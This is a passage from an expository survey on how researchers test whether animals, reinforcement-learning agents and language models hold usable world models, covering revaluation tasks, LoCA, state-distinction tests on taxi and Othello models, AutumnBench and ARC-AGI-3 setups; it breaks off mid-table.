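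They also devised a reward change that a robot using the successor representation fails to adapt to. Suppose room C has a second exit, to box 4, which the robot has never had a reason to use. The tester puts 20 points in box 4 and shows them to the robot. The right door is now worth 18 points, but the robot's entries for that door contain no visits to box 4, because they describe where its old habits would take it. So it keeps going left for 9 points. Researchers call this kind of change *policy revaluation*.

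The successor representation still contains much information about transitions. If $M$ lists the expected visits from each state, counting the current visit, and $T$ holds the one-step transition probabilities under the agent's policy, then $M = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$. Someone who could read $M$ could solve this equation for $T$. The robot's behavior in the transition test shows only that it failed to use this information.

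### Tests on rats and people

These tests began with rats. *Latent learning* (2025) traces the term "latent learning" to Blodgett in 1929 and to Edward Tolman's work in the 1940s. Rats exploring mazes seemed to learn things that were irrelevant to their current goals but might be useful later. Russek and colleagues simulated Tolman's maze experiments. After exploring at random, an agent with a successor representation learned where a reward was and immediately found the shortest path to it. When a barrier blocked its usual route, it still headed for the barrier. Some early experiments suggest that animals can find the detour, so the successor representation alone is unlikely to explain all their behavior.

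Successor representations may explain part of latent learning. A successor representation depends on how the animal moved while it explored, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* uses this property to model latent learning. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models can also benefit from exploring without rewards.

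Another classic test is *outcome devaluation*. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes it as the traditional gold standard. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavor and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then makes one flavor unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. The rat then returns to the levers, which now deliver nothing. If it knows which lever produces which flavor, it should avoid the lever for the devalued one. The test uses two levers because a sick or discouraged rat might press both less.

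Rats usually pass at first, but after long training under some conditions they may press both levers equally often. Researchers interpret this as a shift from planning to habit. A failure at that stage is therefore weak evidence that the rat never learned what each lever does.

Experiments on people have compared reward changes with transition changes. As *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains, participants in the transition version see the final stimuli of two sequences trade places but keep their rewards, so the starting points change in value exactly as they would if the rewards had been swapped. When 58 people played 20 short games that included both versions, they adjusted to both changes, but they changed their preferences less and took longer to answer after a transition change. A mixture of a successor representation and a full model fits these results, since a pure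 successor representation would not have adjusted to the transition change at all and a full model should have handled both changes equally well.

Another possible explanation is that people learn transitions more slowly than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which tested 130 low-risk drinkers, simulated this with a planner whose learning rate was 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Policy revaluation can separate the two explanations because it only requires learning about a new reward, which should be easy for such a planner. In a second experiment that included this condition, people did about as well after a policy change as after a transition change, and worse than after an ordinary reward change. Slow learning of transitions would not explain that pattern.

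### Habits that look like planning

Revaluation yields few data points per participant, because each surprise works only once. Many researchers therefore use the *two-step task*, in which small surprises occur throughout. The participant first chooses action A or B. Action A leads to state a 70 percent of the time and to state b otherwise, while action B leads to state b 70 percent of the time and to state a otherwise. In each state, the participant makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25 and 75 percent.

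Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in b by a rare transition, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was rewarded. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B is the usual way to reach b. Researchers look for this difference over hundreds of trials.

The task gives participants little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner earned a reward on 55.7 percent of trials and the best simple model-free learner on 55.8 percent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no benefit from planning. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a version with clearer differences, in which the usual transition occurs 80 percent of the time and the good state pays off 80 percent of the time, the bad one 20 percent. The good and bad states trade places from time to time. Here the planner earned a reward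 on 64.9 percent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 percent. (Always making the right first choice would give 68 percent.)

But in this version, the standard analysis classified the model-free learner as a planner. After a correct first choice, 80 percent of trials end either with a usual transition and a reward or with a rare transition and no reward. A learner that gets one of these outcomes therefore probably already favored the correct action, which is why it tends to repeat it. A planner repeats its choice after the same outcomes because it takes the transition probabilities into account. An analysis that accounts for whether the choice was correct avoids this misclassification.

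Akam and colleagues found a harder problem with two other agents, which behaved much like planners even under the corrected analysis, although neither predicted where its actions would lead. One learned rules such as "after a reward in state a, choose A". The other estimated which state was currently the good one and took a fixed action for each state. Both also earned more reward than the simple model-free learner, so a heavily trained animal would have an incentive to acquire such habits.

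These habits depend on a stable link between where rewards appear and which first action is right. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* breaks this link by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that action A usually leads to b instead of a. A planner can relearn the transitions and continue, but a fixed rule such as "after a reward in a, choose A" now selects the wrong action.

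### Testing agents that learn a model

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted revaluation for artificial agents. In their setup, called Local Change Adaptation or LoCA, there are two places where an episode can end. Reaching T1 earns 4 points and reaching T2 earns 2, so from most starting points the agent should go to T1. The reward at T1 then drops to 1, which makes T2 the better goal from almost everywhere. The agent learns about the drop only from inside a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, and nobody tells it that the task has changed.

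The researchers then let the agent train in the whole environment again and measured how long it took to recover. At regular intervals, they checked what fraction $f_i$ of test runs reached T2 in time. The *LoCA regret* is

$$\sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that reaches T2 in half of its test runs for the first 1,000 steps, and in all of them afterwards, has a regret of 500. An ideal planner has a regret of 0, because it heads for T2 from the start.

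They first tried the measure on simple agents in a 25-by-4 grid:

| Agent | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|
| One-step model, full planning | 0 |
| The same, learning its model at a tenth of the usual rate | 0 |
| One-step model, updating only the current state's value | 1.7 |
| The same, with an irrelevant feature that multiplies the states by 10 | 15.7 |
| Sarsa, a model-free method | 14.9 |
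| Five-step model, updating only the current state's value | 34.8 |

An agent can thus have a sound one-step model and still do as badly as a model-free agent, if it plans poorly and has many states to update. The five-step model failed for a different reason. It predicted where the agent would be after five steps of its usual behavior, and that behavior led to T1. (A successor representation learned while the agent was heading for T1 would probably fail too, because it would contain few visits to T2.)

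On a version of Mountain Car with two goals, MuZero's regret was between 2.2 and 6.1 thousand steps, depending on its settings, compared with 7.3 thousand for Sarsa, a model-free method. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa but clearly fell short of ideal planning, even on a simple task. PlaNet, which learns a model from images and searches for good action sequences in it, never learned the original task, so the researchers could not measure its regret.

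It is unclear how much of MuZero's lead came from its model. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) point out that better exploration or a better internal representation can also speed up recovery once the agent has access to the whole environment. They therefore replaced the regret with a pass-or-fail test. An agent passes if it performs nearly optimally from anywhere in the environment while still training only in the zone around T1. An agent that never mastered the original task neither passes nor fails.

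Scores can be misleading even among agents that fail. In one of Wan and colleagues' grid tests, Sarsa scored higher after the change than two agents with learned models. Sarsa kept going to T1 for 1 point, while the other two mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing.

The researchers then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2. DreamerV2 trains its policy on futures generated by its model. The agents controlled a simulated two-part arm, saw only images, and could reach either of two targets. Both learned the original task but failed to adapt when it changed.

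### Why they failed, and what helped

Both agents learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. When the old data stayed in the buffer, DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward at T1. When the researchers cleared the buffer at the moment of the change and refilled it with new experience, the model predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks often lose what they have learned when new training data no longer include it, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. PlaNet showed a similar pattern.

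These errors were in the predicted rewards. The agents may also have forgotten transitions, but maps of predicted rewards can't show that. The failures are therefore ambiguous evidence about world models in the sense of one-step transition predictors.

Wan and colleagues offer an explanation for MuZero's result that doesn't require a bad model. MuZero trains its value network on stored targets, which it computed when it visited each state. While the agent is confined to the zone around T1, the stored targets for the rest of the environment don't change, so they still reflect the old reward of 4.

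Search could in principle correct these values, but T1 and T2 are about 80 to 120 steps from the test positions. MuZero runs 50 simulations per move, and each makes the search tree at most one step deeper, so even with a perfect model the search could not have reached either goal and had to rely on the outdated values. Van Seijen and colleagues suspected another cause, that MuZero's learning depends on its usual behavior. This also fits its poor value estimates for unfamiliar policies.

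Wan and colleagues got one agent to pass by changing how it planned. The agent used a version of Dyna, a method that updates values using transitions from a learned model. Their version applied these updates to states the agent had actually visited, and its model was a simple linear one in which learning about one state affects few others. On Mountain Car, the agent adapted quickly and scored near the best possible, even when half of its actions had random effects. A neural-network version still failed, because it either learned from outdated rewards or forgot the reward at T2.

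Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, addressed this problem by changing which experiences the replay buffer discards. When a new experience arrives, the buffer drops the oldest one from the same neighborhood of states, not the oldest overall. Old rewards near T1 soon disappear from the buffer, while the data about T2 remain. With this change, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted effectively, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted much better than before. The method must first use random exploration to learn which states are close together, and that exploration may not cover enough of a complex environment.

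In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024), the agent instead keeps separate models for different regions. When it detects an unusual reward, it clears that region's outdated data and retrains only that region's model. Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer agents adapted effectively with this design. The paper also introduced harder tests with noisy rewards and, in one version, a zone around T1 that becomes slippery after the change. The agents divided the environment into regions by reward, which suits LoCA particularly well. A change that cut across those regions might be harder to handle.

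In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) train a world model across a variety of environments, together with a second network that produces small corrections to it. When the agent enters a new environment, they freeze the world model, and the second network generates a correction from a small batch of new experience. In walking and object-handling tasks with changed rewards, bodies or physics, this method needed only a few seconds of data to outperform both ordinary retraining and a model that adapts by taking recent experience as input. These tests differ from LoCA because the agent can gather data throughout the new environment, so it doesn't have to work out what a change in one part of the environment implies for the rest.

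### A missing model or a slow learning rule?

An agent that learns its model slowly can still pass LoCA. In the grid, the full planner had zero regret even at a tenth of the usual learning rate, because it had enough time around T1 to learn the new reward. Success depends more on whether the new information changes the agent's choices elsewhere.

An agent may need time to adjust to a change even when it needs no further experience. Russek and colleagues simulated a Dyna agent that revises its values by replaying stored experiences between choices. It passed the reward, transition and policy tests with enough replay but failed all three with too little. A version that used replay to update a successor representation still passed the reward test when replay was short. A tester can therefore give a failing agent more replay, without new data, to see whether it already had the information it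 needed. *Latent learning* similarly proposes that memories of individual episodes help agents reuse past experience for purposes the original learning did not serve.

DreamerV2's failure is an intermediate case between lacking a model and learning slowly. Before the reward changed, the agent had learned the rewards well enough to do the original task. Training after the change either preserved an outdated reward or erased correct ones. The test showed that the agent lacked an accurate reward model by the end, but this doesn't mean it never had one.

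Passing a test is more informative if the change is new to the agent. An agent that meets hundreds of LoCA tasks during training could learn the rule "if T1's reward drops, go to T2", just as Akam and colleagues' agents learned what to do after a reward in state a. A tester can guard against this by adding a third goal whose reward stays fixed during training, then making it the best goal for the first time in the test.

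## What have such tests shown about sequence models?

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or other symbol, in a very large number of sequences, so there is no reward for a tester to move. If those sequences record trips through a city or moves in a game, a model that predicts them well may have learned the street map or the rules, or it may predict well without them.

### States that allow the same next token

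Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with five positions and logs each step as "left", "right" or "stay". It can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5, and it picks at random among the moves available. A sequence model reads the log and predicts the next entry.

Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves with the same probabilities, so a model that treats them as one position can still predict the robot's next move perfectly from any of them. Similarly, the maze robot in the previous section could merge two empty boxes because both were worth nothing.

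Merging positions 2 and 3 is harmless for the maze robot as long as the reward stays the same. But the robot can go left twice from position 3 and only once from position 2, so a sequence model that merges them can't correctly predict in both cases whether a second "left" is possible. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model that allows exactly the right next tokens after every possible sequence also allows exactly the right continuations of any length. Correct value predictions carry no such guarantee, since a model can get every value right and every transition wrong.

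However, merging states often adds little to the error that training minimizes, because that error is an average. In a corridor with 100 positions, the robot is at one of the two ends only 1.3 percent of the time. A model that ignores position and gives each move a probability of one third puts, on average, less than half a percent of its probability on impossible moves.

The analogy with planning also fails because next-token training ignores what matters for reward. If the log includes the pictures on a screen, the model is trained to predict them, although a planner could ignore them. A fall down the elevator shaft that happens once in a million trips barely affects the average error, but it may be the most important event for a planner to predict. A model trained only on sensible routes gets little training signal about where odd turns lead.

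### Testing longer continuations

Vafa and colleagues study worlds that are *deterministic finite automata*. Such a world has a finite number of states, and in each state, a token either leads to exactly one next state or is impossible. Street maps and board games fit this description.

Earlier researchers had often checked whether a model's most likely next token was possible. In the corridor, a model that always predicts "stay" gets a perfect score on that test. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh encodes nothing about the board, but its predictions are valid in more than 99 percent of states.

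Their alternative builds on the Myhill-Nerode theorem from the 1950s, which implies that for any two different states of a minimal automaton, some sequence is possible from one but not from the other. In the corridor, "left, left" separates position 3 from position 2. Separating sequences can be much longer and hard to find by chance. For one pair of Connect Four boards, the shortest separating sequence has four moves, and about $9 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate them.

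The *compression* test uses two histories that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model allows after the first history, counting a token as allowed if its probability is above 1 percent. The model fails on the pair if it rejects any of these continuations after the second history.

The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states. Its *recall* is the share of true separating sequences that also separate the histories according to the model. Its *precision* is the share of the model's separating sequences that are correct.

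A model that merges positions 2 and 3 can pass the compression test but does badly on the distinction test. A model that treats position 3 differently depending on how the robot got there has the opposite problem.

### A taxi model without a coherent map

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on three kinds of route: shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, shortest paths found after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

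All three models nearly always predicted a legal next turn, and 97 percent of the routes from the first model were true shortest paths, even though the researchers tested it on new pairs of origin and destination. The compression and distinction tests gave a different picture. So did a test with detours, in which the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one:

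| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision, recall) | Valid routes without detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35, 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37, 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99, 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest-path sequences average about 40 tokens, so when 1 percent of turns are detours, only about a third of routes contain one. Almost a third of the routes failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to cause a failure.

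The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk model's map had streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

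For these maps, the researchers chose origins and destinations at random instead of following the pattern of the training data. The share of valid routes then fell from above 95 percent to between 65 and 80 percent, even without detours. The high scores on ordinary trips therefore depended partly on which trips the researchers chose.

The compression test can make a model look worse than it is for most purposes. If each of the 30 sampled continuations has 20 turns, there are 600 chances to disagree, and a pair of histories would fail half the time even if the model disagreed with itself on only one turn in 870. Vafa and colleagues report that the number of samples makes little difference, however, so the errors are probably concentrated in certain pairs. The random-walk model failed on half the pairs but still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when half its turns were detours,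 and 74 percent of the time when three-quarters were.

A trained model can do well on these tests. Vafa and colleagues also examined two transformers trained on the board game Othello. The one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, and at least 96 percent of its games were valid however often the researchers replaced its moves. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5 percent of its games were valid when the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves at random. The older tests had shown little difference between the two. Varied training data seems to have helped in both Othello and Manhattan, probably because predicting it more often required distinguishing states whose differences rarely show up in expert play or efficient routes.

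The researchers also gave language models logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The score was low because, when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, GPT-4 often gave different answers about whether a further statement could be true. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current systems would perform.

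### What does a model use when it learns something new?

A sequence model may keep track of a state yet not use it for a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests how trained models generalize from a few new examples. The paper calls its method an *inductive bias probe*, after the term for a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it uses only the model's outputs.

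In the corridor, one of their test worlds, the researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1. They then *fine-tune* the model (train it a little further) on 100 histories, each given the label of the robot's final position, and ask it to label other histories. If the model generalizes by position, it should give the same label to two histories that end in the same place. Over many rounds with new random labels, its labels for histories that end in different places should match only about as often as they would by chance.

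Their best-known experiment used simulated solar systems. A transformer trained on 10 million sequences of planetary positions predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law of gravitation, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them.

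The force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search gave Newton's law every time when applied to predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

One objection is that predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the force. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the path alone isn't enough to work out the size of the force. The researchers partly addressed this. In one test, they scaled each planet's forces so that its mass no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor. In another, they included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which in principle reveals the missing masses. They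 also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses and again did not recover Newton's law.

These checks make it unlikely that missing information was the only problem. But the method that recovered Newton's law was given the true state, while the transformer had to infer it from positions. The experiment shows that the transformer did not apply Newton's law after fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence about what the transformer had learned about orbits, because Kepler's geometric rules are enough to predict orbits.

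The researchers ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models from 2025. They gave each model ten of the 450 force values for a solar system, without saying that they were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, but a person might also have failed to guess what the numbers meant.

### Did the models group boards by their legal moves?

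The 2025 paper also tested five kinds of neural network on Othello. After training on game records, all five chose a legal next move at least 99 percent of the time, but they did not consistently generalize by board position. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping together boards that allow the same legal moves.

Two results suggest that the networks tracked the legal moves more closely than the full board. First, a network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Second, the networks were worse at telling boards apart when the legal moves were the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern.

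The grouping was only partial, since a network that had completely merged boards with the same legal moves would have scored 0 on the first measure. Boards with the same legal moves may also look more alike in other ways, and a learner may give them similar labels for that reason instead. The same problem arises in the corridor, where positions 2, 3 and 4 are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for pairs of positions with different legal moves.

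The random labels can also penalize a sensible learner. Someone who understands Othello might guess that two boards differing in one square have the same label, and the probe would count this as a failure to distinguish them. This may help explain why an untrained transformer did about as well as the trained one at treating identical boards alike, and better at telling different boards apart.

The trained transformer was nevertheless much better than the untrained one at learning real facts about the board. After fine-tuning, it identified which color had more pieces with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the untrained one. Networks with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, but the correlation was only moderate for two of the three tasks. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the probe that these models had learned nothing useful about the board.

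### Exploring first and answering questions later

These tests measure what a model learned from a fixed set of sequences, while AutumnBench, the set of grid worlds from the first section, tests whether an agent can learn a new environment by experimenting. Each of its 43 environments has one six-option multiple-choice task on hidden frames, one task on rule changes and one on planning.

Warrier and colleagues reported an overall score of 90.2 percent for people. For each problem, they used the 80th percentile of 20 attempts rather than the average, to represent someone making an effort. The AI models had one attempt per problem. The best of the original five, o3, scored 27.5 percent. In a 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9 percent overall, with 56 percent on planning but only 20 percent on detecting changes.

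Some of the difference came from how people and models explored. People often reset an environment and repeated nearly the same actions with a small change, which helps isolate the effect of one action. They also waited to see what would happen without any input. Resets and waiting made up a quarter of the different actions that people tried, but less than 7 percent for each of the original models. People triggered 92.5 percent of an environment's rules at least once while exploring, compared with 69 to 83 percent for the models. Most of the models scored higher in environments where they had triggered more of the rules.

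An agent can have a correct transition model and still score low on AutumnBench. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that had the true program of every environment, and it scored well below people on all three types of task. On planning tasks, it searched at most ten steps ahead. Success can also be misleading, because an agent that acted at random reached the planning goal within 1,000 steps about 40 percent of the time on average, and always did in nine environments. The tasks on hidden frames and rule changes are harder to pass by luck, although guessing among six frames succeeds one time in six.

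More recent models are much better at exploring unfamiliar environments. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported a large lead for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning, which helps the model explore and plan on its own in such environments. The AutumnBench scores therefore describe only the particular older models tested.

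### Does an agent act the same in a simulated world?

Some developers use a language model as a simulator. For example, an AI agent that shops online can practice on pages the model predicts, so it needs fewer visits to the real site. Researchers usually judge such a simulator by how closely its text matches the real page. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for judging it by whether the agent makes the same decision on the predicted page as on the real one.

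They compared two damaged versions of a state. One lacked irrelevant content, such as products the agent didn't want, and the other lacked the item the agent needed for its next action. A good measure should give the first a higher score:

| Measure | Irrelevant content missing | Needed item missing |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Behavior consistency | 0.76 | 0.10 |

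Word overlap favored the worse state because it had lost less text. The behavior measure uses a second language model, the *reference agent*, and an action from a recorded session. It compares how likely the reference agent is to take that action in the predicted state and in the real one:

$$\text{score} = \exp\!\big(-\,|\bar{\ell}_{\text{predicted}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{real}}|\big),$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability of the action's tokens. If the average probability per token is 0.8 on the real page and 0.4 on the predicted one, the score is 0.5. A page that makes the action too easy loses points as well, because agents would then succeed more often in the simulator than in reality.

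Huang and colleagues also used this score to train simulators. To test a simulator, they let an agent act in it, then replayed the agent's actions in the real environment. They measured how often the replayed actions succeeded on tasks the agent could complete when acting in the real environment directly. On the shopping site WebShop, this success rate rose from 34.5 to 48.3 percent for a small agent, Qwen3-8B, but only from 73 to 74 percent for GPT-5. The share of pages that the simulator predicted exactly stayed at 79 percent. Gains in other settings were less consistent.

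This approach resembles value equivalence, since the simulator is allowed to be wrong about anything the agent ignores. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it enables. But the result depends on the reference agent. If that agent never reads reviews, the simulator can invent them without lowering its score, and an agent that does read them will be misled. The score also checks only the recorded action, which might have a probability of 0.5 on both pages while the remaining probability shifts from "go back" to "buy the wrong item".

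More accurate predictions do not always lead to better plans. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) compared changes in one-step accuracy with changes in planning success for models that predict an internal representation of the next state. On three tasks, the average change in planning success was between −1.3 and +0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Small differences are hard to interpret in such tests because results can depend heavily on the planner's random seed. On one task, changing the seed moved the success rate of a single unchanged model between 58 and 84 percent.

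### Which errors can each test detect?

A model can fail one of these tests and pass another because they look for different errors:

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss or misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the next token possible? | Moves that are impossible now | Merged states that differ only several moves later |
| Compression | One state treated as several | Several states treated as one |
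| Distinction | Several states treated as one | One state treated as several |
| Inductive bias probe | State that the model doesn't use in a new task | State that it has but fine-tuning doesn't bring out |
| AutumnBench | Failure to learn or use the rules of a new environment | Whether exploration, the model or planning was at fault |
| Behavior consistency | Errors that change how likely a recorded action is | Errors that the reference agent ignores |

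Telling a model the rules helps narrow down the cause of a failure. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gives language models explicit rules and a list of operations on a grid, then asks for the final grid, so a wrong answer can't come from failing to discover the rules. Six models did well on single operations but gave a completely correct final grid much less often after longer lists of operations. Some of the wrong grids were nearly right, and others were wrong almost everywhere. The final grid alone can't show whether a model kept track of the state but made a mistake at one step, or never kept track of it.

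## Does failure show that a model is missing, and can the agent's internals tell?

An agent needs more than an accurate world model to succeed. Suppose the delivery robot from the first section knows where the elevator and the stairs lead, but still fails to deliver a parcel. It may look only one step ahead and never work out that the landing leads to the office. It may act on habit without consulting its model, or misunderstand whom the parcel is for. The tester may have set it up so that it forgets its earlier steps. In each case, someone who sees only the undelivered parcel could wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't know the building.

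### Agents with a perfect simulator

A tester can check whether poor predictions are the problem by giving the agent good ones. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models (language models that also take images) try out actions in an exact copy of their environment whenever they chose. The agents had to cross a frozen lake, find their way through realistic rooms, move objects with a robot arm and solve Sokoban puzzles.

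These are the averages over all four tasks for five of the models:

| Model | Cases in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, and the largest average gain was 2 percentage points. Some models rarely used it, which explains why it didn't help them. But Llama-4-Maverick used it on every Sokoban puzzle and solved only 3 percent of them. GPT-5 did best on Sokoban, solving 14 percent of the puzzles with the simulator, up from 6 percent without it.

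Sokoban requires long plans because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck permanently. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. A simulator shows where a move leads, but the agent still has to choose which moves to try. Qian and colleagues examined the failures, using GPT-4o to help label them, and found agents that repeated the same actions in loops, kept replanning without making progress, or misinterpreted the simulated results.

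When the researchers instructed the agents to simulate every action first, success fell further. The procedure may have caused part of this drop. As the paper describes it, simulated steps count toward the same limit as real ones, so an agent that simulates every action can use only half its steps to act. Each simulation also starts from the real current state, so the agent can't build on an earlier simulation to look further ahead.

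Ignoring a simulator can also be sensible. In a second set of tests, the same models answered questions about images and could ask a video generator to show how a scene would look after a change. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1 percent of the questions. The generator's images sometimes contained errors, and access to it made almost no difference to accuracy.

### Misread tasks and unsuitable setups

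A capable agent may fail because it pursues the wrong goal. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but a tester could mistake this kind of failure for a missing world model. If the delivery robot takes a parcel to the wrong office by the best possible route, its failure is no evidence against its model of the building.

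Whether an agent succeeds can depend as much on how it must express its actions as on the goal. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands. When each prompt listed the available commands, the model solved 56 percent of the tasks at least once in 64 attempts. Without the list, the same model, with the same knowledge of kitchens, solved 1 percent, because 98 percent of its steps produced no valid command.

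A more striking example comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of interactive puzzles without instructions mentioned in the previous section. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this was the score on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and that the same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard one. (The scores measure how efficiently an agent solves the puzzles compared with people, so 70.3 percent doesn't mean that it failed 30 percent of them.)

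The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of the model's predecessor, explains that the standard setup is the same for all developers and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's memory. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and at least 96.7 percent on the adapted one.

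The low scores of earlier models looked like failures of reasoning before anyone had compared different test setups. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize found three systematic error patterns in 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines similar failures by GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found a larger gap with GPT-6 Astra.

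ARC Prize still considers the standard setup a fair test because it believes a future general AI should be able to succeed under those conditions. A low score may show that a model lacks the useful skill of deciding what to write down. But it is poor evidence that the model can't learn how an unfamiliar game works, since the same model does so almost perfectly when it keeps its earlier reasoning.

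GPT-6 Astra's notes also give some direct evidence of what it had learned. It used its own shorthand to record rules, unfinished plans and the positions of objects. One note gave the turn, the player's coordinates and the direction the player was facing. In a separate test, ARC Prize let the model write code, and it built programs to model each game, including one that checked its predictions against what happened. Notes and programs like these are explicit world models, though an agent might not act on everything it writes.

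### Better scores without better predictions

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and credit an improvement to a better world model when it has some other cause. Developers now train some agents to predict what they will observe after each action, hoping that better predictions will lead to better choices. Even if the agents then succeed more often, the training may not have improved their world models. To test whether it had, Che and colleagues changed what the agents learned to predict.

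In the ordinary version of this training, an agent earns a reward when its prediction resembles the real next observation. In a second version, the researchers replaced the correct observation with a real one from some other moment, so the agent earned rewards for predicting the wrong thing. In a third, a coin flip decided each reward. These are the results on ALFWorld with the list of commands:

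| Training | Correct predictions | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Correct observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
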